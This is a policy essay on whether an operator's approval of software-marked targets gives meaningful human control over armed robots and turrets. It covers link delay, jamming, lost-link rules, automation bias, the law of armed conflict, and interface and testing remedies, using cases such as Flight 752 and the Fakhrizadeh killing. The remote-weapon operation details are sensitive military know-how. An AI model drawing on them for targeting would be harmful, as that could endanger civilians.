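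Crews also remember that waiting can be fatal. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi jet for about an hour, and the captain chose not to engage it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Bode and Watts note that the Navy then gave its captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire, a year before the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner.

### Why the picture on the screen is already old

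Unlike a Patriot crew, which sits close to its radar, the operator of an armed robot may be kilometres away from it, and the distance adds delay. The robot's computer has to compress each video frame and send it over the link, and the operator's computer has to unpack and display it. The operator then needs time to react, and the command has to travel back.

In a hypothetical example, the video reaches the operator 0.4 seconds late, the operator takes 0.5 seconds to react, and the command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the gun, for a total delay of 1.1 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves about 1.7 metres, a car at 15 metres a second moves 16.5, and a drone crossing at 25 metres a second moves 27.5. Someone steering the gun by hand would miss all three without aiming ahead. The delay also makes steering clumsy, because the operator tends to correct again before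 the first correction appears on the screen.

Some of this delay is unavoidable. A signal relayed through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes roughly a quarter of a second each way even with perfect equipment. Satellites in low orbit cut this travel time to a small fraction, but compressing and displaying the video still takes time.

Designers can avoid the aiming problem by moving the tracker onto the robot. The operator picks a track, and software beside the gun keeps it aimed using fresh video frames. The delay then hardly affects accuracy, but the operator still has to make decisions from delayed video. If a child runs out from behind the car, the operator sees it 0.4 seconds late, takes time to react, and then sends an order to stop, which takes another 0.2 seconds to arrive. The total is 1.1 seconds, during which a gun firing 14 rounds a second would fire about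 15 rounds.

The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, is the best-known reported use of software to overcome such a delay. He died on 27 November 2020 as he drove towards his country house east of Tehran. Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi reported in the New York Times article *The Scientist and the A.I.-Assisted, Remote-Control Killing Machine* (2021) that Israeli agents had put a machine gun on a robotic mount in a parked pickup truck, and that the person who fired it was more than 1,000 miles away. The gun was an FN MAG, the Belgian weapon on which Bullfrog's M240 is based.

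Sending the picture to the shooter and the command back to the gun took an estimated 1.6 seconds in total, not counting the shooter's reaction time. Software reportedly corrected for this delay, the truck's shaking as the gun fired, and the car's speed. The gun fired 15 rounds in under a minute. Fakhrizadeh's wife, who was sitting beside him, was unhurt.

If the report is right, software aimed the weapon but people identified the target. Using a camera in a second car parked earlier on the road, the team had confirmed that Fakhrizadeh was driving. They had planned the attack around him for months, so the operator, unlike a soldier watching a village through a robot's camera, didn't have to work out in a few seconds who he was.

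The account rests largely on unnamed American, Israeli and Iranian officials, and nobody has published the software or a recording. Israeli officials had reason to make the operation sound impressive, and Iranian officials had reason to blame advanced technology for their own security failure. Early Iranian reports described gunmen at the scene, while later ones described a satellite-controlled gun with artificial intelligence. The reported 1.6-second delay is plausible for a satellite link, but it is uncertain how much the software contributed.

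### Jamming, and how Ukraine's robots stay in contact

A jammer transmits on the frequency a receiver is using, strongly enough to drown out the intended signal. The video and the commands travel in opposite directions to different receivers, so one can fail without the other. If only the video fails, the operator may still be able to fire but sees a frozen or broken picture. If only the commands fail, the operator can watch the robot but can't stop it. Ground robots also lose contact without jamming, because hills and buildings block radio signals to and from their low aerials.

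Ukrainian and Russian forces have dealt with this partly by avoiding ordinary radio. Some drones and ground robots trail a thin glass fibre that carries the video and commands. Nobody can jam it, but it can snag or break. Many Ukrainian ground robots use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which is harder to jam than a local radio but depends on one company. On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said it was down along the entire front. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine blocked unregistered terminals, and Russian units that had been using them lost their connection.

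Most of Ukraine's armed ground robots in 2025 and 2026 were remote-controlled machine guns on wheels or tracks. An operator drove, aimed and fired them from a shelter. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, which used one of these robots, a Droid TW 12.7 with a heavy machine gun, claims that it held a front-line position for 45 days. Soldiers had to service and reload it regularly. The claim is some evidence about endurance and keeping a link working, but little evidence about automated targeting.

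The functions that have moved on board are mainly those that a lost link would interrupt. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, describes small attack drones whose operators choose a target and let software steer the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. Bondar reports that this raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures are for flying drones, and they measure whether the drones hit the target the operator chose, not whether the choice was right.

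Gun turrets for shooting down drones have been automated further. In May 2025, United24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, presented a turret called Sky Sentinel as needing very little human involvement, with software doing the work from search to firing. As far as public accounts show, an operator ordered each burst on the ground robots, whereas the only human decision with Sky Sentinel may have been to switch it on. Most of this information comes from makers, units and fundraisers who want orders or donations, so it is better evidence of what people were trying to build than of how the weapons were usually used in combat.

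### When the link fails after an approval

The US rule on lost communications is in the passage of Directive 3000.09 that the Army quoted for ATLAS. When the link to an uncrewed vehicle degrades or fails, its semi-autonomous weapons may attack only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. A robot that loses contact may therefore complete an approved attack if its designer and commander allow it.

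If robots always hold fire when they lose their link, an enemy can stop them from firing by jamming it. But if they always finish an approved attack, jamming leaves no one able to call it off. The danger then depends on how long ago the operator approved the attack and how quickly the situation can change.

If the link fails one second after an operator approves an attack on a hostile drone in clear sky, completing the attack seems reasonable. The robot still has an unbroken track, and the drone will arrive in a few seconds and is unlikely to become harmless in that time. If the approved target was a truck that then drove behind a barn, and the link failed 40 seconds later, the truck that comes out may be a different one, or it may have picked up passengers. When the target is a person, even a second or two matters, because he may drop his weapon and raise his hands when the operator can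 no longer see him or stop the gun.

The directive's limit on time and area applies here too. A robot with no link can't get further input from an operator, so it must stop once the time its commander intended has run out. The limit is only as strict as the time the commander sets, and an hour would easily be long enough for the truck to change.

People have faced the same choice when they lost contact with their superiors. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops, an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran was expecting cruise missiles in reply. According to Bode and Watts, the operator saw an aircraft on the radar and tried to get permission to fire, but couldn't get through because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. Because the radar was short-range, the operator had about ten seconds to interpret what it showed. The operator fired on the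 aircraft, which was Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, and all 176 people on board died.

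## Is approving a machine's target enough to count as human control?

A person decided to fire on Flight 752, but it would be odd to say the operator controlled what happened. The missing element is usually called "meaningful human control", a contested standard for how much a person must understand and influence an attack.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) date the rise of the term "meaningful human control" to the UN talks of May 2014. Its vagueness probably helped it spread. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control*, ask whether the control is meant to be over the technology itself or the wider situation in which someone uses it. The British campaign group Article 36 wanted control over each individual attack, while others meant something different. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, report that the UN experts have since moved to "context-appropriate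 human judgement and control", which is no more precise.

Critics of approval by button make an argument with four steps:

1. To control an attack, a person must understand the target and its surroundings, and be able to act on that understanding.
2. An operator who sees a marked image for a few seconds often lacks this understanding.
3. So the press of the button is often not control, even if the gun cannot fire without it.
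4. The operator still carries the blame when the shot is wrong.

The third step follows from the first two, so anyone who thinks approving a machine's target is enough for human control has to dispute the argument's claims about what control requires, what operators can know, or who gets blamed.

### What control requires

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, sets a high standard for human control in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He writes that a commander or operator must know the full situation in the target area when the attack starts and be able to notice changes since it was planned. They must also think actively about the attack, have time to weigh the target's importance and the likely harm to others, and have a way to stop it quickly.

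With many ordinary weapons, no one person could pass this test alone. A gun crew firing shells at a map reference 20 kilometres away cannot see the target. The crew relies on an observer who can, and on officers who chose the target and checked what was near it. This is a reason to consider everyone involved in an attack, as defenders of automated weapons also argue.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, criticizes the debate for focusing only on the weapon and its technology and neglecting the human decision to use it. Before a launch, people choose targets, study the area, pick a weapon and set limits on its use. With a gun turret, a commander may have already exercised much of the control before the operator sees any marked target, by closing the airspace, grounding friendly drones and restricting the gun to one arc of sky.

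In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) accept part of this. They propose two conditions for such control, neither of which requires a person to look at each target just before the shot.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one condition for human control "tracking". The whole system, including the operator, screen and gun, must respond to the reasons that matter to the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. If a commander wants no children hurt, the system must be one that would hold fire if children were there, and a day without children doesn't show that it would. The two authors give the example of a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs without error, but did it by detecting snow in the background. A husky in the snow would have fooled it. Similarly, an operator who approves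 every target the machine marks on a range full of tanks is usually right, but would also have approved a tractor.

The other condition is "tracing". Among the people who design or use the system, at least one must both understand what it can do and its possible effects, and accept that others can rightly hold them responsible for it. Control fails if the programmers know the software's weaknesses but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the software. The Patriot units of 2003 came close to this, because the crews never learned what the testers knew.

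Roorda's reply therefore works only where commanders understand the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow Dan Saxon's list of what a general should consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. A general can't answer the first question with only a maker's announcement that gives no error rates.

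Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "meaningful human command" as the standard. Many Western armies already work by mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Robots could receive orders in the same form. Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision is slow and gives an enemy a radio link to attack.

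In their hypothetical example, an uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway because the purpose of the mission is to save the soldier. The commander approves this afterwards.

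This is sensible for an ambulance. An armed robot doing the same would fire outside its limits because nobody answered, and a commander's later approval could not undo the harm. The US rule on lost links would forbid this if it meant firing at a new target. Stating limits beforehand is the part of the proposal that could suit weapons, as long as the robot keeps to them when it is out of contact.

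### What the operator can know

Sharkey ranks five ways of dividing targeting between a person and software. He prefers that a person deliberate about a target before starting any attack, and thinks that choosing from the software's list of targets could be acceptable if the person has enough time. He calls the other three unacceptable: software that picks one target and waits for approval, software that picks one and gives a person limited time to veto it, and software that attacks without human involvement.

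His objection to the veto is stronger. With a veto, the attack goes ahead unless somebody acts, which reverses the legal presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. He made the same objection to ATLAS, the US Army's targeting project, telling Army Technology that a person who can only veto a robot's choice does not have meaningful human control. But the site had described US policy as letting operators veto the machine's proposals, which is looser than the directive's rule on selection. His criticism therefore fits the rules for ATLAS less well than it fits a gun that fires after a countdown unless someone stops it.

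Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why approval and veto differ in kind. Approval is constitutive, meaning that nothing happens without it, whereas a veto is corrective, meaning that a person can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. If the operator faints or looks away, a gun that needs approval will not fire, but one that only allows a veto during a countdown will. Older scales of automation put approval and veto on neighbouring steps, as if one were just slightly more automatic than the other.

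So it is hard to see why approval should be judged the same way as a veto. Sharkey's case against approval rests largely on automation bias. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which people who approved the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when the recommendations were wrong. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't account for the occasions when the computer was right and the person alone would have been wrong.

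Sharkey has a better argument about missing information. When people judge quickly, they build a story from what they can see and ignore what might be missing. His example is a man firing a rifle, who looks hostile, though a look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf that hunts his goats. If the operator's image is cropped so that the wolf is out of view, more concentration or better training wouldn't help.

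Baum and Laux ask whether a person could have reached the same judgement without the machine. In their example of someone who could not, a surgeon sees tissue boundaries only because a display draws them. An operator with a clear, wide picture of a quadcopter could recognise it without the software's label. An operator who sees only a few warm pixels inside a box labelled "drone" has to rely on the label, so their approval mostly repeats the software's classification. Baum and Laux also point out that clicking "approve" doesn't make someone the overseer of a process when their approval is a required step in it.

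In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accuse writers and companies of using "human in the loop" as some firms use green slogans, to reassure people without disclosing anything awkward. They recommend asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has shown it. They are writing about AI decision systems in general, and they concede that a robot's sensors, controller and motors form a real loop that a person can join, but their question is still worth putting to gun makers. Allen Control Systems insists that a person gives final confirmation on Bullfrog, but it has not published how often operators reject a target the machine has marked or how often they are right to do so. The confirmation may work well, but outsiders cannot tell without that information.

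People without software also shoot the wrong things, so an operator who approves a machine's targets should be compared with one who has the same few seconds and no targets marked by software. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies, by Vaccaro and others, in which people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The pairing lost accuracy where the AI was the better judge and gained it where the person was. If that holds for armed robots, requiring approval might make a very good drone recogniser slightly less accurate. Approval would be most valuable for telling farmers from fighters, where the software is little help. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* warns that some tasks people are given in the name of meaningful control, such as watching a weapon until impact in case they need to abort, are highly prone to human error.

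Taking longer to check a target can also get people killed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 drones attack a base in a week, and a slower check lets three more of them through, one of which kills somebody. The slower check is justified if it prevents one shot at a helicopter with a crew of four, but clearly not if it only prevents the loss of two friendly drones. So the right amount of checking depends on what else might be in the sky, which the commander can partly control but the operator mostly can't.

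### What the law requires before an attack

The law of armed conflict puts its duties on people and states, whatever weapon they use. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic duties below.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty also requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel the attack if the target proves unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

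| Duty | What an operator can do from a screen | What has to come from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Look again, ask by radio, wait | Where friendly forces and civilians are, and how often the marks are wrong in this place |
| Weigh civilian harm against advantage | Notice people near the target, if the picture is wide enough | How much the target matters, and who is likely to be in the buildings |
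| Choose a less harmful method | Hold fire until the background is clear | The choice of gun, its arc of fire and its settings |
| Call off the attack | Refuse, or order a stop if the link works | News of changes the camera can't see |

An operator can do part of each of these but probably can't do any of them alone. Proportionality is the hardest, because someone must judge how much destroying this truck would help the whole operation and also predict what the gun will do. ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* notes that air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally run on simple, rule-based software, and that target recognition based on machine learning could add a new kind of unpredictability.

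States have disagreed about who counts as a person who plans or decides on an attack. Switzerland declared that these duties bound only officers at battalion level and above, but withdrew the declaration in 2005. Britain stated that only people with the authority and the practical possibility to call off an attack have a duty to do so. On that reading, the operator of a gun with a working stop control has the duty until the gun has fired its last round.

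The law thus fits shared control better than it fits Sharkey's single well-informed person. It lets people divide the duties, provided someone carries out each one. Shared control fails when a commander assumes that the operator will verify the target and the operator assumes that the commander would never have switched on a gun with unreliable marks. An army also can't easily plead that a check was not feasible if its own engineers chose a display without room for one. They had time to consider that choice, and the duty to choose a suitable weapon and method already applied.

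### Who carries the blame

Critics fear that the person who approves a machine's target may become a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

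One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they had to infer it from a tank, and they misjudged it because the tank stayed full. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

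Another case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise her, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. Days later the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but that he wouldn't rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish argues that attention went to the last person in the chain and away from those who had decided what that person would see and have to do. She doesn't claim that the people who were blamed did nothing wrong. The Uber driver may have been looking at her phone.

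A gun's records could easily produce the same result. In the hypothetical case of the two men by the wall, an investigator who trusts the log will blame the operator, even though the operator had identified the right man.

But operators don't always take the blame. Elish, who studied how the public sees fault and not legal liability, writes that not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the press reported it, months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. The military record is mixed too. The Patriot crews were not disciplined, but the captain of the Gettysburg lost his post. In Iran, ten people stood trial over Flight 752, and the commander of the missile unit received the longest sentence.

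The opposite failure is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022) defines in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. An inquiry that excuses everybody may be no better for the family of someone killed by mistake than one that picks a scapegoat.

Criminal law leaves room for such a gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An operator who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter, on a machine's advice and with a poor picture, will therefore seldom be guilty of a war crime. An operator who approves without looking is more likely to be punished, at least through military discipline. Commanders can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about, but an honest mistake is not a crime, so the commander may not be liable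 either. The state is still responsible for its forces' unlawful acts, whoever fired, and can owe compensation.

ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* quotes a principle the UN experts adopted in 2018, that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), which argues for meaningful human control in the US military, cites the common view that a human in the loop helps to ensure that an actual person is accountable. Human approval does identify a person, but whether that is the right person to hold accountable depends on who chose the threshold, the picture shown to the operator, the time limit and the number of targets per operator. Those people rarely appear in the firing log.

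### A drone over an empty field

Suppose software marks a small drone over an empty field beside a base with closed airspace, and the operator has eight seconds to approve the shot.

Sharkey's ranking makes this arrangement unacceptable because the software picked one target and the operator only had to approve it. That seems wrong here, since there is little to deliberate about and the airspace closure already indicates whose drone it probably is. The tracking condition is a more useful test, because it depends on whether the gun and operator together would have held fire for a light aircraft. Approval is a real check if the picture is clear enough for the operator to tell the two apart.

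However, the field has to be empty well beyond the edge of the operator's screen, because machine-gun bullets that miss a drone can land more than 3 kilometres away. The operator can't see that far and shouldn't have to. A commander can restrict the gun's arc of fire before anyone switches it on, which does more to reduce this danger than the operator's decision to fire.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) suggest if-then rules in which the mission, the place and the way a weapon works determine how much human control the law requires for that use. Under these rules, approving a machine's suggestion could be enough when the target is a drone but far too little when it is a person.

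### A person at a border fence

At night, software marks a person carrying something long near a border fence. If the two countries are at peace, the rules for police apply instead of the law of armed conflict, and international standards allow officers to shoot to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. A label of "person" or "rifle" on a screen doesn't establish that anyone's life is in danger.

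The critics are right in this case, and hardly any of the replies to them work here. Waiting usually does little harm. A commander can't settle the question in advance by closing the area, because smugglers, refugees and lost hikers cross closed areas. A mission-command-style order to the robot would have to describe a threat to life in terms that software can check. The spoken warning reported for South Korea's sentry gun was a better procedure, because the person's response adds evidence that wasn't in the first image.

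In wartime the person may be an enemy soldier, and the operator may have less time to decide. But the person may also be trying to surrender. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) concludes that concerns about human agency, responsibility and dignity could rule out using autonomous weapons against people, and might limit their use against equipment, depending on the risk to human life. A gun that waits for approval isn't autonomous in that sense, but the same concerns apply to the approval if the operator can't tell who the person is.

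### One hundred approvals in an hour

An operator who approves 100 targets in an hour without a break has an average of 36 seconds for each. That could be enough time to check drones in a clear sky, so the pace alone doesn't show that the operator has stopped checking, though a lack of refusals may.

A count of approvals can't show whether an operator is checking targets unless we also know how often the recogniser is wrong in that place. To use invented figures, suppose 5% of the targets it marks are wrong. An operator who refused 90% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones would approve 100 in a row only about 1% of the time, so such a run would be strong evidence that the operator was approving targets without checking them. If only one in 1,000 were wrong, the same operator would approve all 100 about 90% of the time, and the run would be almost no evidence of that.

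In Baum and Laux's terms, this operator is a gate in both cases, because no shot happens without the press. The tracking condition distinguishes the two cases because it depends on what the operator would have done if the machine had marked the wrong target.

If the 100 marks were people, 36 seconds each would almost never be enough to find out what they were doing and why. An operator who kept up that rate would be failing to make checks the law requires, unless someone else had already made them. A commander who set the rate, or gave one operator too many guns to work more slowly, would have decided in advance that nobody would check.

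## Ways to make the operator's decision more reliable

An operator can approve the wrong target because they press too fast, follow a wrong label, lack the information to judge, or have stopped looking carefully. A remedy for one of these errors may do little for the others. Much of the evidence on remedies comes from cockpits, hospitals and airports, or from computer experiments with volunteers, so the effects may be larger or smaller for operators of armed robots.

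### A second press and a second person

A separate arming step mainly prevents slips of the hand, like those of the students who shot friends in the hallway experiment by Wilson, Head and colleagues. Having to reach for a different control gives the operator a moment to stop. The experiment didn't test such a step, so it is only indirect evidence. A one-second step would hardly matter with a parked truck, but it would take up a third of the available time when a fast drone leaves the operator three seconds.

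An operator who has mistaken a farmer for a fighter will rarely correct the mistake when asked to press again, because the same person is looking at the same picture with the same belief. Pressing again can also become a habit, like clicking "OK" on an "Are you sure?" message. A second press is more useful if the operator sees new information first, such as a wide picture taken after the first press. Such a picture might have shown the swap between the two men by the wall.

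A second person can catch errors the first misses, if the two don't make the same errors. The table continues the invented example of 59 marks a day, 49.5 of them wrong, and an operator who approves 90% of the right marks and 10% of the wrong ones. With two people, the gun fires only if both approve.

| Arrangement | Right marks approved, out of 9.5 | Wrong marks approved, out of 49.5 | Share of approvals that are right |
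|---|---|---|---|
| One careful operator | 8.6 | 5.0 | 63% |
| The same operator presses twice and catches one wrong approval in ten | 8.6 | 4.5 | 66% |
| Second person agrees with 95% of approvals without checking | 8.1 | 4.7 | 63% |
| Second person checks, but half the marks that fooled the first also fool the second | 7.7 | 2.5 | 76% |
| Second person checks, with fully independent errors | 7.7 | 0.5 | 94% |

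Choosing a senior officer as the second person isn't enough to make the two people's errors independent. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the scans correctly when the AI's rating was right and about 46% when it was wrong. So the second person should judge before seeing the machine's label or the first operator's answer, and should ideally know something the first doesn't. For example, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed someone who knew which aircraft were due back more than it needed a second person looking at the same symbol.

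If two operators had to agree before firing, a gun staffed around the clock by three operators in eight-hour shifts would need six. Two people who must agree also refuse more real targets than one person would, and each may check less carefully because the other is there. These drawbacks are easier to justify when the target is a person and waiting is safe than when three drones are 11 seconds away.

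### Judging before the label appears

To reduce automation bias, a designer can hide the software's classification of an object until the operator has recorded their own. The software would put a plain box around the object and show its type and score only after the operator had pressed "target", "not a target" or "can't tell". Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for designs that make people think first. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) lists them among the interface changes meant to reduce overreliance on AI.

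Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several of these designs in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants chose substitutes for high-carbohydrate ingredients in pictured meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Under these designs, people followed wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. Soldiers who dislike having to decide first could defeat that design by pressing any answer to reveal the label.

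Recording an operator's first judgement doesn't stop the operator from abandoning it. Holbrook's participants all answered first and still reversed most of the answers that differed from the robot's, though the West Point cadets, who also answered first, seldom changed their answers to match wrong advice. An armed robot therefore needs a rule for when the operator's judgement differs from the robot's, such as no firing until the operator has looked at a new picture or a second person has judged the target. Without such a rule, the recorded judgement is mainly useful to investigators afterwards.

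A first judgement that takes three seconds per mark would add about three minutes to a day with 59 marks. But it would use up most of the 3.7 seconds that an operator handling three drones has for each one. It is also never fully independent, because the operator can already see from the box that the software has found something.

### Giving the operator more to see

A second sensor helps when it fails under different conditions from the first. In daylight, a colour camera may still show a drone that a thermal camera has lost against a warm wall. At night the colour camera may show nothing, so an army has to check how often both fail together. Sending one low-resolution wide picture with each cropped one would show the surroundings that the crop leaves out, and would take little of the radio link's capacity. Sending another robot to look from the side gives better information, but it can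 take minutes and may expose that robot.

Showing the operator how uncertain the system is about each mark is meant to prevent a different error, trusting a weak mark as much as a strong one. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator with an aid that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence stalled less often because of ice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. This benefit depends on the displayed confidence matching the system's actual accuracy, which it may not do in an unfamiliar place, where the operator most needs the warning.

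In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, US Army researchers Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose a controller that determines whether an analyst reviews a detection. It combines the software's confidence score, the commander's tolerance for risk and the likely danger to civilians and friendly troops. A doubtful detection goes to an analyst. A confident one can move straight to the next stage, but a person always gives the final authorisation.

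Lowrance and colleagues let the recogniser's most confident detections skip the analyst because staffing is limited. If ten analysts share 1,000 detections and spend 30 seconds on each (invented figures), the last one waits 50 minutes, and a vehicle can drive a long way in that time. But confident mistakes also skip the analyst. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that recognisers make mistakes on unfamiliar pictures, and they defend the shortcut partly by citing the final human check. The officer who makes that check may assume that someone has already removed the false detections, even though nobody has reviewed the most confident ones.

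Under the same proposal, analysts would also search some of the sensor pictures themselves, without cues from the machine, for targets the software never marked. They might then see some of the 37 objects that the software discarded in the earlier example, which measures that concern only marked objects leave out. The extra search takes analysts away from the queue, however, so an army short of staff would be tempted to cut it first.

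### Making refusal as easy as approval

If approving a target takes one tap but refusing it takes two menus and a typed reason, a tired operator who isn't sure will approve more often than if each took one tap. Making both choices one tap requires almost no extra time or staff. A third button for "can't tell" would hold fire and ask for another picture, so that an unsure operator doesn't have to choose between shooting and dismissing the target.

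Making refusal easier could lead operators to dismiss real targets just to clear their screens. A refused object should therefore stay visible, and the system should present it again if it does something new. If officers question every refusal after a shift but no approvals, operators will learn that approving causes them less trouble.

### Limits set before the gun is switched on

A commander can limit the gun to certain types of target, a set area, a set period and a set number of engagements per approval. These limits reduce the harm a bad judgement can do and can also make the marks more accurate, but they don't improve the operator's judgement.

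Suppose 8 of the 10 real targets in the earlier example appear in one narrow sector, along with 192 of the 990 other objects. A robot that searches only that sector marks 7.6 real targets and 9.6 other objects on average, so 44% of its marks are right instead of 16%. With the same recogniser, the operator has about 17 marks to check instead of 59. However, the gun will never engage the two real targets outside the sector, and an enemy who learns where the sector ends can exploit the unsearched area.

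Limits on direction, hours and number of engagements work even when the recogniser is wrong, because they depend only on the gun's bearing, a clock and a counter. A rule that allows fire only at drones fails if the software labels a light aircraft "drone". A careless press can lead the robot to fire at five wrong objects if each approval covers five engagements, but at only one if each approval covers one. Approving five engagements separately against a swarm takes four more presses, and a commander may reasonably decide that five per approval is acceptable in closed airspace. Someone has to update the limits when circumstances change, for example when a friendly helicopter is due at noon.

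Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would make such limits a design requirement. It covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones if they use AI to recommend, prioritise or engage targets, so it would apply to such a gun even if an operator approves every shot. Commanders would restrict each system's actions, targets, area and time, and the system could not widen these limits without explicit human authorisation. If it couldn't finish an attack within them, it would have to stop until people had reviewed the situation.

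### Wrong advice on purpose

Operators who have only seen a machine be right have little reason to check it. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make some wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though the training didn't remove the problem entirely.

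Armies could train gun crews the same way, which would take simulator time and instructors. But if half the practice marks were wrong and only one in 20 was wrong in the field, crews might refuse too many real targets. Instructors therefore need to know the recogniser's error rate in the field, which differs from place to place.

The effect of training also fades, so airports test their baggage screeners on the job. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and a message reveals the test after the screener responds. Airports do this partly because people often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

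A gun with a good recogniser rarely marks the wrong thing. Hidden tests would show operators some known non-targets with marks on them, to measure false approvals, and some known targets, to measure misses. Frequent tests would also make operators less surprised by wrong marks. They might then catch more of them, but this is inferred from the baggage and tool searches, not from findings about weapons.

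Showing operators fake targets to test them is harder to do safely on a gun than on a baggage scanner. A fake target must never make the weapon move or fire, and nobody should be answering a test when a real drone arrives. Testing only while the gun is disarmed solves both problems, but operators then know that the targets can't be real. If the designer hides this by making the armed and disarmed screens look alike, an operator may forget which state the gun is in, much as a Patriot officer apparently lost track of the batteries' automatic mode in 2003. The best compromise is probably to run unannounced drills in quiet periods, with the disarmed state clearly shown.

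A small number of tests also gives only a rough estimate of one operator's error rate. An operator who wrongly approves 2 of 20 test marks could plausibly have a true error rate from 1% to 32%. With 20 errors in 200, the range narrows to about 6% to 15%.

Records let people find out why a shot was fired, though they don't prevent that shot. If the system saved the pictures the operator saw, how long each was on the screen, and the picture at the moment of firing, someone investigating the swap by the wall would see that one track number had been attached to two different men. Viewing times can show that an operator looks at every target for only half a second, or that a unit never allows more. But they don't measure how much the operator thought, and operators who know they are being timed can wait before pressing. Reviewing the pictures takes staff time, which is a larger burden than storing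 them.

### Testing the person and the machine together

Because the recogniser and the operator make some of the same mistakes, separate tests can't show how reliable they are together. A useful trial would compare the machine alone, people alone, people with the machine, and people with the machine plus one of the measures above. It would take place somewhere new to the recogniser, with crews who have had weeks to get used to the software and who get as much time to decide as they would in combat.

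A single accuracy score would not measure how well an operator tells correct marks from wrong ones. An operator who refused all 59 marks in the earlier example would be correct on about 49.5 of them and score 84%, although the gun would never fire. The careful operator scores only a little higher, at 90%. On a range where 95% of the marks are correct, an operator who approved everything without looking would score 95%.

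Testers should therefore report separately the share of wrong marks that people approved and the share of right marks that they refused. A commander can then weigh the risk of shooting down a helicopter by mistake against the risk of letting a drone through. Most of the measures above reduce one error but increase the other, as the second person does in the table. A combined score could make such a trade-off look like only an improvement or only a loss.

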